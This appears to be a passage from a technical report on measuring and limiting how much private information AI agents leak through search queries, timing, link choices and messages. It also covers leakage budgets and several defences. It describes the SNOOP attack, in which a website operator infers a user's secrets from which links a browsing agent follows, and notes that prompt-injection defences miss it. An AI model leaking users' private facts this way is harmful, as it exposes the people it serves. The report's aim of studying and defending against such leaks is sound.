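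A fixed schedule wastes requests if it is too fast and delays the agent if it is too slow. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a component that delays a system's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. The component predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them at those times. Timing leaks new information only when an output is late and the component has to change its schedule. The component doesn't need to know how the system works, so the idea is suitable for a language model.

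A simple version shows how to calculate the limit. The component starts by releasing one request per second. Whenever no request is ready on time, it doubles the interval and never shortens it again. The observer can learn only the times of these misses.

In a session of 3,600 seconds, there can be at most 11 misses. The first takes up at least one second, the second at least two, the third at least four and so on, and 12 misses would need 4,095 seconds. The first miss can occur at any of 3,600 moments or not at all, which gives 3,601 possibilities. At the two-second interval there are at most 1,801 possibilities, at the four-second interval at most 901, and so on. The total leak is therefore at most

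log₂ 3,601 + log₂ 1,801 + log₂ 901 + … ≈ 76 bits,

where the sum has 11 terms. If the agent could instead choose freely each second whether to send a request, the limit would be 3,600 bits.

The limit also grows slowly with session length. A session ten times as long could leak at most about 123 bits, because each further miss doubles the interval between requests. For a session of T seconds, the limit is roughly half the square of log₂ T. The drawback is speed, since after 11 misses the component would release only one request every 34 minutes.

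A developer who wants a lower limit can allow fewer misses and send dummy requests once those are used up. With two misses allowed, the hour-long session could leak at most 22.6 bits through timing. Askarov and colleagues show that components of this kind can meet any chosen limit if the user accepts slower performance.

Wu and Ford (2015) put such a component in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a shared computer. It paced the output of complete operating systems such as Linux, whatever language their programs used. A developer could run an unmodified agent in such a virtual machine. The limit would cover only when requests left the machine, so the developer would have to add any information in their destinations and sizes to the total.

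## Measuring leakage through search queries and personalised results

An agent's search queries can leak information in two ways. In query leakage, the company running the search engine infers private facts from the wording of the queries. In profile leakage, the engine uses the queries to update a profile of the user, and that profile may later affect results, suggestions, recommendations or advertisements that someone else sees. Researchers have measured query leakage by agents, though not in bits. No one has published a measurement of the profile leakage that an agent causes.

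### What the wording of a query reveals

An agent that has read that its user has coeliac disease may, when asked for a restaurant, search for "gluten-free restaurants nearby", which suggests the condition without naming it. Counting the possible queries gives no useful limit on the leakage, because a query of ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry 133 bits.

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to combine a company's private documents with public web pages. A second language model, acting as the observer, saw only the agent's web queries, in order, and tried to work out facts from the private documents.

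In one example, the agent searches twice for the growth in a supermarket's online traffic in 2020, then for the year in which Instagram's share of some content was 15%. The agent needed the answer to the first question to ask the second, so an observer can deduce that the supermarket's traffic grew by 15%, even though no single query includes this fact.

The team trained an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in two ways:

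| Version of the agent | Tasks fully solved | Tasks with a leak | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained only to solve tasks | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained to solve tasks and protect privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for success alone made the agent search more, which gave the observer more evidence. The privacy-trained agent also searched more than the original, so its lower leak rate must come from how it worded its queries. The share that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%.

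Instructions were less reliable than training. A privacy warning reduced the untrained agent's leak rate only to 25.5%, and did so mainly by making the agent send fewer queries. When Roh and colleagues told a shopping agent not to use irrelevant information, its rate of oversharing rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, although they tested this with only 13 invented users.

The leak rates depend on the observer. On a subset of 100 tasks, replacing the observer and judge with Claude Opus 4.7 raised the privacy-trained agent's rate from 7.3% to 14.3%. The rates also don't convert into bits, because a task counts as leaking if any of the observer's answers or claims is even partly right, including by luck. To measure leakage in bits, a tester could choose the growth rate at random from 16 values before each run. If the observer then named the right value 40% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance, min-entropy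 leakage would be log₂ 6.4, or about 2.7 bits.

A simpler signal is whether a search query contains a particular kind of word. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 shopping questions to three AI search engines, with and without a short description of the buyer. When the description included a wish to spend as little as possible, the engines' own web queries contained a price word in 86% to 96% of cases in three of the four product sectors. Without a description, the figure was 25% to 46%.

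If an observer of these queries considers the two kinds of buyer equally likely, checking for a price word would raise their chance of guessing correctly from 50% to between 70% and 86%, a min-entropy leakage of 0.49 to 0.77 bits. Much of this may be required disclosure, since a budget is relevant to shopping.

### From the query to someone else's screen

Profile leakage passes through a chain:

secret → queries → profile → results → observer.

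The data-processing inequality implies that the observer can't learn more about the secret than is transmitted by the step that passes on the least information. Suppose an agent searches for information about its user's medical condition, which is one of eight equally likely conditions. The search engine files the user under one of four interest categories, each covering two conditions. On each results page, it shows an advertisement for that category with probability 0.2 and a general advertisement otherwise. The observer is a housemate who uses the same computer and sees one page.

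| Link | What happens | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Secret to queries | The queries name the condition | 3 bits |
| Queries to profile | The engine keeps only the category | 2 bits |
| Profile to results | One page in five shows the category's advertisement | 0.4 bits per page |
| Results to observer | The housemate sees the advertisement | 0.4 bits per page |

The search engine learns all 3 bits, while the housemate learns 0.4. The housemate's chance of guessing the condition rises from 12.5% to 20%.

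The step that most limits the leak can change over time. If the engine chooses each advertisement independently, a housemate who sees ten pages has an 89% chance of seeing at least one for the user's category. The leak is then 1.79 bits, and the housemate has a 46% chance of guessing the user's condition. More pages cannot raise the leak above 2 bits or the chance of a correct guess above 50%, because the profile doesn't distinguish between the two conditions in a category.

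This limit assumes that the housemate has no other source of information. If the search box also suggests the user's past queries, the housemate can read the condition there, and the four categories offer no protection.

### Early evidence from suggestions and recommendations

*Private Information Disclosure from Web Searches* (Castelluccia, De Cristofaro and Perito, 2010) describes how Google's search suggestions could once leak the earlier searches of signed-in users. The suggestions included those searches, and Google sent these users' identifying cookie unencrypted, so someone on the same network could copy it and request suggestions in their name. The team tested this with volunteers.

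About 440 requests per person recovered an average of 164 past queries from each of ten volunteers. That was 65% of the searches in which the volunteer had clicked on a result and 34% of the complete history. The personalised suggestions repeated past queries word for word and were marked to distinguish them from general suggestions, so the observer could read the queries directly. After the team reported the problem, Google suspended these suggestions and encrypted the page that displayed a user's history.

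Recommendations based on many people's behaviour can also reveal what one person did. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like* (2011), studied lists such as "customers who bought this item also bought". An observer who already knew some of a person's purchases watched the public lists for those items. If another item rose in many of the lists at once, the observer inferred that the person had just bought it.

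On LibraryThing, a site where people catalogue their books, the team followed three active users for four months, starting with 200 known books for each. It inferred about six more books per user with 90% accuracy using strict settings, and 58 books with 50% accuracy using looser ones.

In a test on Hunch, a site that collected answers to personal questions, researchers inferred 74% of eight simulated users' hidden answers by watching how public statistics changed. A method that used the statistics only to predict likely answers was right 34% of the time. If no better prediction was possible, min-entropy leakage was about 1.1 bits per answer.

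Ordinary search results seem to have revealed less. In the main early study, published in 2013 and extended as *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannak and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users and had each person's browser run 80 searches. Two new accounts ran the same searches at the same time, and the differences between their results showed how much results varied by chance. Beyond that variation, 11.7% of results on Google and 15.8% on Bing differed because of personalisation. Most of the personalisation on Google reflected the user's location.

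The team then created artificial accounts that differed in one feature at a time. Being logged in and searching from a different place each affected the results. Thirty days of different searches, clicks or browsing had no measurable effect, except that on Google a search could change the results of another made within about ten minutes. Hannak and colleagues caution that their method can detect personalisation but cannot prove its absence. They ran the experiments in 2012 and 2013 and did not examine advertisements, so their results do not rule out profile leakage today.

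### Personalisation in AI search

AI systems appear to respond more strongly to information about the user than traditional search engines do. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI agents, reports a case study in which agents cited sources that matched users' preferences or party affiliation. It concludes that agents are more like personalised social media than traditional search engines in this respect.

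To measure the effect on sources, Monaco and colleagues divided the number of sources that two answers shared by the number that appeared in either. Answers to the same question with the same buyer description scored 0.39 on average for GPT-5.5, 0.33 for Perplexity's Sonar and 0.23 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing the description lowered the scores by only 0.07 to 0.08. Adjusting for how similar the engines' queries were reduced this drop to between 0.01 and 0.035, which suggests the buyer's details affected the sources mainly by changing the queries.

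Chance variation is therefore a bigger problem than it was for conventional search. In one of Hannak and colleagues' checks, two identical browsers scored 0.998 on the same measure. A tester who compared one AI answer from each of two users would find that many of the sources differed, even if the users' profiles had no effect.

This experiment put the buyer descriptions in the prompt, so it did not test a stored profile. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) comes closer by examining the memories that AI providers store about users and add to the model's input. An observer who saw only the model's output could sometimes tell whether a particular memory had been in the input, even when the output never mentioned it. This is evidence about the link from profile to results, but the memories did not come from an agent's searches.

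### Why profile leakage is the hardest to measure

A search may affect results long after it is made, so a test that ends after a day could miss the leak. Hunch took two to three weeks to update its statistics, and updated different parts on different days. During a six-month test of the music site Last.fm, Calandrino and colleagues saw only one update, after about four months. By then, one listener's choices were mixed with those of millions of others. For one user, their method made 557 correct inferences, but these were only 21% of the inferences it made.

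Accounts often have more than one user. An agent normally searches through its owner's account, so the profile combines the agent's searches with the owner's, and perhaps with those of a partner or child. This makes it harder for an observer to tell whose searches led to an advertisement, and for a tester to tell whether the agent's did. Everyone who uses the account is also an observer, because they see the personalised results.

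The ranking system is the third obstacle. A tester outside the company does not know what the profile contains, how many values it can take or how it affects a page, so they cannot apply the counting bound to the profile. Companies also change their systems, test different versions on different users and run data centres whose results do not always match. The tester can mistake any of these for an effect of the secret.

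Studies of agents have mostly avoided these problems by leaving profiles out. Roh and colleagues reset the browser between tasks, and Gurung and colleagues examined each task's queries separately. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, names inference across sessions as one of the two least-protected risks.

### A paired-account experiment

A tester could adapt Hannak and colleagues' control accounts to measure profile leakage from agents. For a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the user has a certain condition, the experiment could run as follows.

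1. Create accounts in groups of four, with the same settings, location and starting history. In each group, two agents receive a file that lists the condition and two receive an otherwise identical file that does not.
2. Have all four agents carry out the same tasks through their accounts for a month, and record their queries.
3. Take the agents away. From every account, have a script send the same neutral queries at the same moment, and save the results, suggestions and advertisements. Leave enough time between queries to prevent one from affecting the next.
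4. Repeat these checks after an hour, a day, a week and a month, using separate groups for each delay so that earlier checks do not affect the profile.
5. Train a guesser to identify the file from the saved pages, and test it on groups that it has not seen.
6. Run further groups in which the agents search without logging in and with no shared cookies or internet address. If the leak passes through the profile, it should disappear.

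Accounts with the same file differ only by chance, so differences between accounts with different files show the effect of the secret only if they are larger than this chance variation. The tester can also use the recorded queries to measure query leakage in the same experiment and see how much of it reaches the results page.

The sample size is the number of accounts, since a thousand pages from one account all reflect the same profile. With 100 test accounts, the guesser would have to identify at least 59 correctly to beat chance at the usual 5% level. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 59% implies a leak of at least 0.02 bits. An accuracy of 52% would be significant only with about 1,700 accounts. A search company could run this experiment far more easily than an outsider, because it could create the accounts and inspect the profiles.

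### Decoy queries

Hiding real queries among false ones is one way to reduce query leakage. TrackMeNot, a browser tool, does this for people. According to *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025), it builds the false queries from words in news feeds, and the user can choose feeds on particular topics.

Suppose an agent's real query is about one of eight equally likely conditions, and it adds decoys about three others chosen at random. If the search engine cannot tell which query is real, it narrows eight possibilities to four. The leak falls from 3 bits to 1, but the agent sends four times as many queries. With n possible topics and k decoys, the leak is

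log₂(n / (k + 1)).

Each doubling of the traffic therefore reduces the leak by only one bit. With 1,000 possible topics, an agent that sends three decoys with each real query still leaks about 8 of the 10 bits.

Fresh decoys also fail over repeated sessions. The real topic appears every time, but each of the other seven appears in three sessions out of seven on average. After two sessions, an average of about 1.3 wrong topics have appeared in both. After four, an average of about 0.24 have appeared in all four, so the engine can usually identify the real topic. The agent can keep the leak at 1 bit by dividing the eight topics into two fixed groups of four and always searching for the whole group that contains the real topic.

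These figures assume that an observer can't tell decoys from real queries. A decoy taken from the news would stand out among questions about one illness. *Distortion Search* cites an earlier finding that, for this reason, disguising keywords with complete security is intractable. Decoys can also create a false profile of the user, which could affect the user if someone acts on it.

Jeong and colleagues tested decoys only against a network observer, who could not read the queries. No one has yet measured how well decoys protect an agent from the search engine.

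When the search doesn't need the private detail, removing it is more efficient because it adds no extra searches. *Need to Know* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a query before it leaves the user's side, keeping what the task requires and dropping other sensitive facts. The system then combines the retrieved material with the original question locally. This method cannot hide a condition that is itself the subject of the search.

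### Private information retrieval

Private information retrieval is a family of cryptographic methods for fetching an entry from a database without revealing which entry. In a simple version, two companies hold identical copies of a medical reference work with eight entries. To read entry 3, the agent picks a random subset of the entries and asks the first company for their bitwise sum. It asks the second company for the sum of the same subset, but with entry 3 added if it was missing or removed if it was there. The two replies differ only by entry 3, so the agent can recover it.

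Each company sees a random subset that is equally likely whichever entry the agent wants, so the rows of its channel matrix are identical and the company learns 0 bits about the choice. But if the companies compare their requests, they can identify the entry immediately.

Larger databases require more data transfer and computation. In this version, the agent sends each company one bit per entry, which would be 125 megabytes for an index of a billion pages. Other versions send far less, and some need only one company. But unless the company prepares the database in advance, it has to process every entry for each query, because skipping an entry would reveal that the agent did not want it. A machine that reads 10 gigabytes per second would need 100 seconds to read a one-terabyte index.

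Web search is harder still, since the engine has to rank pages against the query rather than look up a numbered entry. There are no published measurements of the resources this would require for a browsing agent or how much leakage it would prevent. For a small collection, such as a medical encyclopaedia, the agent can download everything and search it locally, which reveals only that the user has a copy. If the agent then opens a page on the live web, the website's operator still sees which one.

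## Setting a leakage budget and enforcing it

A leakage budget limits how much an observer may learn. Setting one means choosing a number, deciding which leaks count towards it and making the agent comply. Researchers have built working budgets for text that agents send to cloud models and to each other. For browsing, the defence that worked best against SNOOP hides which link the agent chose, but it doesn't set a budget in bits.

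### From an accepted risk to a number

The number should follow from the chance of a correct guess that the user is willing to accept. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, give a formula for this. If a secret has m equally likely values and the user accepts a chance r that the observer guesses it, the budget in nats can be at most

r ln(rm) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − 1/m)).

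This is the full version of Fano's inequality, used in reverse to find the most an agent may leak while the observer's accuracy stays at or below r. If the values are not equally likely, 1/m is replaced by the observer's best chance of guessing the value without seeing the agent's behaviour.

A random six-digit code holds 13.8 nats. A budget of 4 nats is less than a third of that, yet it allows an observer a 34% chance of guessing all six digits. Keeping that chance to 0.1% requires a budget of about 0.006 nats.

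The budget also depends on the measure. Maximal leakage limits the factor by which the observer's chance can grow, so the largest budget under that measure is ln(rm). The table gives both budgets in nats.

| Secret | Chance of a blind guess | Accepted chance | Budget for mutual information | Budget for maximal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 0.0001% | 34% | 4 | 12.7 |
| Six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.006 | 6.9 |
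| One of eight conditions | 12.5% | 25% | 0.058 | 0.69 |
| Yes-or-no fact | 50% | 55% | 0.005 | 0.095 |

The budgets for mutual information are much smaller because the average can stay low even if an agent occasionally discloses the whole secret. An agent that posted the whole code in one session out of 1,000 would leak only 0.014 nats on average, but the observer would have a 0.1% chance of learning the code. The agent's maximal leakage would be 6.9 nats, which is the limit in the second row.

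### What a budget has to state

A complete budget names the secret, the observer, the measure, the period and what happens when the budget runs out. For the shop page with nine links, it could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Secret | Which of eight conditions the user has, wherever the agent read it |
| Observer | The shop's operator and everyone with whom the operator shares logs, counted together |
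| Measure and ceiling | 1 bit of maximal leakage, which keeps the chance of a correct guess at or below 25% |
| Period | For as long as the user wants the condition kept private |
| When the budget runs out | The agent always takes the general link |

Under this budget, an agent that visits once could follow the matching link with a probability of at most one in seven. If the developer expects ten visits and divides the bit equally among them, the limit falls to about 1% per visit.

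Suppose a developer resets the budget after every visit. The agent follows the matching link one time in seven on each visit, and the meter never shows more than 1 bit. But if the operator can connect ten visits to each other, it has an 81% chance of knowing the condition after the tenth. The reset period should reflect how long the secret matters. A monthly reset may suit an access key that the user replaces every month, but a diagnosis may stay the same for life.

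Yuan and colleagues recommend keeping one running total per document, because budgets add up over answers about the same private material. If a developer allowed 0.006 nats per answer to protect a six-digit code, 100 answers could use 0.6 nats, and the limit on an observer's chance of guessing the code would rise from 0.1% to about 6%. A total for each document can still miss leaks of a fact that appears in several files, such as a diagnosis repeated in a hospital letter, an insurance form and a calendar entry. The total should therefore cover each fact across every file that contains it.

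A leakage total attached to an account also restarts at zero when the user opens a new account, even though the operator may still be able to link the two through an IP address, a cookie or a payment card. An operator could even trigger resets by making the agent log in again.

Observers can also pool what they know. If eight companies each have a separate budget of 1 bit, the agent could leak up to 8 bits to them in total, more than enough to identify one of eight conditions. Leakage can also grow along a chain of agents as each passes its work to the next. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) derive a bound on this growth, measuring leakage as mutual information, and conclude that limits on individual agents cannot guarantee privacy for the whole system.

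*OCELOT* (Xie and Li, 2026) describes a system with one leakage budget per task, shared by all recipients. A language model labels the private details in each outgoing message and proposes edits, such as replacing a date of birth with an age range. A separate program with no language model looks up how many bits each detail leaks and multiplies that number by a factor that depends on how much the user trusts the recipient. It allows the message only if the total stays within the budget.

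In their example, an agent buying a flight has a budget of 4 bits. Sending the passenger's name uses 1.2 bits and the date of birth 1.4 bits. The airline needs both and has a factor of 1, so the message uses 2.6 bits. A less trusted flight-search company has a factor of 2, so the same message would use 5.2 bits and exceed the budget.

With this shared budget, a single recipient identified the secret in 1.2% of tests, while four cooperating recipients did so in 6.8% and eight in 11.9%. Against four systems that kept no running total, four cooperating recipients succeeded in 33.6% to 71.5% of tests. Recipients can still learn more by cooperating under a shared budget, but the budget limits what they can learn together.

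The total charge never exceeded the budget in 22,585 runs, which is guaranteed because the program refuses any message that would go over. Xie and Li separately tested whether the charges were high enough by having language models guess the secrets. When they used stronger models than those that had set the charges, the true leakage exceeded the charge in 7.9% of cases. An additional safety margin reduced this to 4.7%. The budget applies to the content of messages, so an agent's choice among a website's own links would not count against it.

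### When the budget runs out

Stopping the agent when its budget runs out gives the operator something new to observe. Suppose the shop agent spends its budget only when it follows a link for a condition, and stops visiting once the budget is gone. An agent whose user has no condition would never run out, so the operator could infer from a sudden stop that the user has one. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that what an agent declines to do can reveal a secret.

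The timing of the refusal can also leak information. If an agent may run out of budget at any of 20 steps, or not at all, there are 21 possible outcomes, so the timing alone can leak up to 4.4 bits.

A developer can prevent this by deducting the same number of bits from the budget for every step, whatever the agent does. If each page offers 30 links and the option to stop, the counting bound is 4.95 bits per step, so a 20-bit budget always allows four steps. The observer can predict this cutoff and so learns nothing from it. The drawback is that steps that leak nothing use up as much of the budget as any other.

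The agent could instead act as it would without the secret, which on the shop page means taking the general link. Switching to this behaviour is harder to notice than a refusal, but the switch still depends on what the agent has done, so the developer has to count its effect towards the total leakage. Many tasks have no equivalent of the general link. In that case, Xie and Li's system tries progressively less revealing versions of a message, and if none is both useful and within the leakage budget, it blocks the message or asks the user. Asking is safe only if the observer cannot tell that the agent has paused.

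### How ADLER charges for text

Yuan and colleagues built a system called ADLER for people who want a large cloud model's help with a private document. The document stays on the user's device, where a small model reads it. The cloud model receives only a version of the task that the user has approved, such as the question without the document. The two models then write the answer together:

1. The device sends the approved text to the cloud.
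2. The cloud model writes the continuation it considers most likely and returns it with the probabilities of its 64 leading candidates for each token.
3. At each position, the device turns these probabilities into a public reference, which is what the answer would be based on if there were no private document.
4. The small model scores each possible token by how much the document supports it, and the device raises or lowers the token's probability accordingly.
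5. The device calculates a charge for this change and deducts it from the budget. If the charge is too high, the device makes a smaller change.
6. The device picks a token at random using the adjusted probabilities. If it matches the cloud's token, the device moves on to the next one. If not, the device sends the cloud the answer so far and asks it to continue from there.

The charge for a token is

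Σ p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)),

where q(x) is the probability of token x in the public reference and p(x) is its adjusted probability. This quantity is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the document changes nothing, and it grows as the document makes unlikely tokens likely.

For example, suppose a user asks whether they can afford a transfer of $5,000. The cloud model, which hasn't seen the user's bank statement, gives "Yes" a 10% probability and "It" (as in "It depends on your balance") 90%. The small model has read the statement and would raise "Yes" to 80%. This would use 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.9), or about 1.36 nats, of the budget. If only 1 nat remained, the device could raise "Yes" to no more than about 69%. Once the budget ran out, the device would follow the public reference for the rest of the answer.

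Yuan and colleagues prove two results. First, the messages to the cloud reveal nothing about the document beyond what the answer reveals. Each message is a part of the answer, and it ends where the answer departs from the cloud's text or where that text runs out. Anyone who has the approved text, the cloud's replies and the finished answer could therefore reconstruct every message. The result holds even if the cloud sends misleading replies.

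Second, with a budget of β nats, the mutual information between the document and everything the cloud receives is at most β for any prior. The limit on correct guesses follows from this bound. The proof covers the effect of running out of budget, because the total charge stays within the budget for every possible answer.

Neither result covers timing, which could leak information if the small model takes longer on some documents than others. The second result limits only the average leakage, so a rare answer could still reveal a great deal.

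### Testing ADLER with planted codes

To test the first result, the researchers hid a random six-digit code in each of 96 documents. Half the questions asked for the code and half asked about something else. They compared ADLER with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and a large model accepts or replaces them. If the small model has read the private document, its drafts can contain private facts, and the large model receives those facts even if it rejects the drafts.

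Speculative decoding never put the code in its answer, so an audit of the answers alone would have found no leak. But it sent the full code to the cloud in rejected drafts in 5 of the 48 sessions that asked for it. ADLER never sent the code except as part of an answer. With 48 sessions of each type and no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6.1%, at 95% confidence. The researchers also reconstructed all 57,372 recorded exchanges from the answers and the cloud's replies, which should be possible according to the proof.

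With an unlimited budget, ADLER's answers gave the cloud the code in 46 of the 48 sessions. With a budget of 4 or 16 nats, they never did. At 4 nats, the proof limits the cloud's chance of guessing the code to 34%. At 16 nats, it guarantees nothing, because the budget is larger than the information in the code.

### What the budget costs in accuracy

The researchers measured the loss in performance on 300 school-level arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. The approved text replaced every number with a placeholder, so the cloud model could work out the method but not the answer. The small model had the numbers but reasoned poorly.

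| Method | Correct answers | Average charge |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, numbers hidden | 1.2% | None |
| Small model alone | 10.6% | None |
| ADLER, budget of 16 nats | 1.2% | 16 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 32 nats | 6.0% | 32 nats |
| ADLER, budget of 64 nats | 49.0% | 59 nats |
| ADLER, no limit | 76.9% | 72 nats |
| Program run on the device | 69.1% | None |
| Cloud model, full problem | 87.0% | Not applicable: the cloud receives the numbers |

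With a budget of 16 nats, the score barely improved, and with 64 nats it improved about two-thirds as much as it did with no limit. The figures for 32 and 64 nats come from a single run, in which the unlimited version scored 75.3%. Every answer under the unlimited version used more than 16 nats, because the solutions worked through each problem step by step with the real numbers.

The cloud model wrote the program, a short Python function that used the placeholders, and the device ran it on the real numbers. This method disclosed only the approved text, provided the program had no network access and the device did not share the result. It was 8 percentage points less accurate than unlimited ADLER.

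These scores count only answers in the requested format, which puts the small model at a disadvantage. Accepting other common formats raises the small model's score to 41.0% and ADLER's to 83.4%, while the program's stays at 69.1%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters instead of 0.5 billion scored 67.0% by itself, almost as high as the program. For arithmetic, the program and this larger model are therefore both reasonable options for a user who cannot accept any disclosure.

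Questions about documents needed fewer nats. With the smaller model, half of the answers used 10 nats or less. On one set of questions that required combining several passages, a budget of 16 nats raised the F1 score from 0.097 for the cloud model alone to 0.157, about the same as with no limit. But a 16-nat budget is too large to protect a six-digit code. In these tests, the budgets that clearly improved the answers were too large to guarantee much protection for a short secret.

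ADLER governs text sent to a cloud model, not browsing. If an agent on the user's device reads a medical file and then follows link 3 on the shop page, ADLER's ledger does not record the click. The shop's operator may then learn the condition even if almost nothing leaks to the cloud. If the click depended on the file only through ADLER's finished answer, the budget would also limit what the click reveals, by the data-processing inequality.

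The same kind of charge could in principle apply to links, using the agent's behaviour when it has no file as the reference. Suppose an agent with no file takes the general link 90% of the time and each of the others 1.25% of the time. The original shop agent would then be charged about 2 nats per visit. With a budget of 0.058 nats, which keeps the operator's chance at or below 25%, an agent could follow the matching link in at most about 7% of visits. Yuan and colleagues did not test this use.

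### Budgets that are not in bits

*MNC* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different unit for messages between cooperating agents. The application's developer supplies several versions of each type of message, each revealing a different amount of information. An agent arranging a meeting could send its user's full availability with the reasons, a redacted summary or just one suitable time. The software chooses whichever version has the lowest estimated risk while still allowing the recipient to do its job.

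A model calibrated on earlier examples gives the conversation a risk score, and the increases in that score from each message may not add up to more than a budget B. The researchers tested five budgets, running each one 600 times across three language models. To measure leakage, they had five attackers guess the private fact, first from the final output alone and then from the agents' internal messages too. The table shows the largest improvement.

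| Budget B | Tasks completed | Largest gain in attackers' accuracy | Runs in which the system abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42.1% | 1.2 percentage points | 24.6% |
| 0.2 | 49.2% | 2.1 percentage points | 17.1% |
| 0.5 | 54.8% | 3.5 percentage points | 9.4% |
| 1.0 | 56.7% | 4.8 percentage points | 5.2% |
| 2.0 | 56.5% | 6.2 percentage points | 4.7% |

The budget limits a score that depends on the calibration, so a budget of 0.5 does not mean half a bit. The score also has no fixed relation to an observer's chance of guessing correctly, and 0.5 in another application could allow more leakage or less. The budget is useful because the researchers measured what happened at each setting. For example, raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 increased leakage without helping the agents complete more tasks. But those measurements apply only to the five attackers tested, and a better one could learn more.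 One of the five could see failures and budget outcomes, so the results account for some leakage through refusals.

If no message fits the budget, the system can pass the private part of the task to a trusted program that returns only a result or a failure code. On 400 tasks that often needed private evidence, this raised the completion rate from 64.1% to 80.4%. But in the main tests it lowered the rate from 47.3% to 37.8%, and many runs failed because the other agents could not continue with the limited reply.

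### Fetching every link and choosing locally

For browsing, Liang and colleagues propose a defence against their own SNOOP attack called Selection-Obfuscated Retrieval. When the agent opens a page, the software first fetches everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked. The agent then reads and chooses among local copies, so its choices produce no requests. If the agent needs something the software has not yet fetched, the software requests it together with randomly chosen pages, in a shuffled order.

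On the shop page, the software would fetch all nine links every time. The rows of the channel matrix would then be identical, so the operator would learn nothing about the user's condition from the requests.

The results on live-web copies were less complete:

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| F1, users' questions on Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Precision (share of the observer's conclusions that were right) | 0.87 | 0.29 |
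| Recall (share of the true concepts that the observer found) | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Page fetches per question | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Model running time per question | 224 seconds | 285 seconds |

The F1 score fell by more than half, but recall hardly changed. The observer still found nearly all of the true concepts, but it also reported more than two wrong ones for each right one. For facts in users' profiles, recall rose from 0.87 to 0.99 while precision fell from 0.75 to 0.27.

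A large fall in F1 can accompany a small fall in leakage. For a rough estimate, suppose the observer starts with 1,000 equally likely subjects, one of which is correct. Without the defence, a precision of 0.87 means a shortlist of about 1.15 subjects for each correct one, a gain of about 9.8 bits. With the defence, a precision of 0.29 means a shortlist of about 3.4, a gain of about 8.2 bits. The defence would have removed only about 1.6 of the 9.8 bits, because tripling the length of a shortlist reduces the gain by log₂ 3 bits. The real figure depends on whether the observer can tell which entries are more likely.

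Much of the remaining leakage probably comes from the third part of the defence, which mixes real requests with random ones. As with decoy searches, an observer who sees several sessions can look for subjects that recur. The time when the agent needs another page may also depend on the secret, so the software would have to send requests on a fixed schedule to hide it.

Fetching every link is practical only if the page has a manageable number of them. An operator could offer thousands, and the software would then have to choose a subset without using any private information. Some links also trigger actions. An agent can read every organisation's event page to hide which one interests the user, but it cannot register the user through all of them. For such actions, it has to choose a general option or accept the leak.

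### Why existing defences missed the leak

Liang and colleagues also tested four existing defences against SNOOP. The table gives the results for Stack Exchange questions.

| Defence | What it does | F1 | Trials with a usable series of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.89 | 94% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text from the web so that the model does not treat it as instructions | 0.86 | 89% |
| Firewalls | Removes suspected instructions from incoming pages and unnecessary details from outgoing requests | 0.88 | 87% |
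| Task Shield | Blocks web requests that do not help with the user's task | 0.88 | 88% |
| FIDES | Labels private data and checks the labels before each request | 0.87 | 92% |

None of the defences made much difference to the F1 score, and the same was true of the conversations and user profiles in the other dataset. The defences look for hidden instructions, private text or irrelevant actions, but in SNOOP's tests the agent followed a relevant link, with an address supplied by the website, to help with the user's task.

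*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, a system that tracks private data by labelling each piece of data with who may read it. Before the agent sends data to a website or a person, FIDES checks that the recipient may read everything in the message.

The designers prove that this enforces a property called explicit secrecy. The property takes the agent's sequence of actions as given and requires that those actions have the same effect on public data whatever the private data contain. If the agent opens link 3 on the shop page, the request for link 3 looks the same whichever condition is in the file, so the action satisfies the property. The condition affected which action the agent took, but explicit secrecy does not cover that influence. This is Denning's distinction between explicit and implicit flows. The property also does not cover timing or network packet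 length.

Stricter labelling could block the request for link 3, but it would also block every other request to a public website. Liang and colleagues labelled the user's question and private context as confidential, but SNOOP obtained usable choices in 92% of trials, so their version must have let such requests through.

A FIDES policy can permit a yes-or-no reply from the system's isolated model where it would block free text. But the labels don't track the total number of bits released. Combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, even though the two replies together can carry 2 bits. To enforce a budget this way, the system would need to count the bits released about each secret, much as L3M's design counts bytes.

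## Whether a leakage budget works as a safety specification

A safety specification states what a system must or must not do. It has to be precise enough for two inspectors to reach the same verdict, and an outsider has to be able to check whether the system complies. Complying with it must prevent the harm it targets and still let the system do its job.

The earlier budget for the shop page, which allows 1 bit of maximal leakage about the user's condition, is a convenient test case.

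### Testing a budget against the requirements

A leakage budget's strongest point is its precision. If the budget names the secret, observer, measure and period, two inspectors with the same channel matrix will calculate the same number. A promise to leak "less than 2 bits" is ambiguous if it doesn't name the measure, because the original shop agent leaks 1.8 bits under mutual information but 2.38 bits under maximal leakage.

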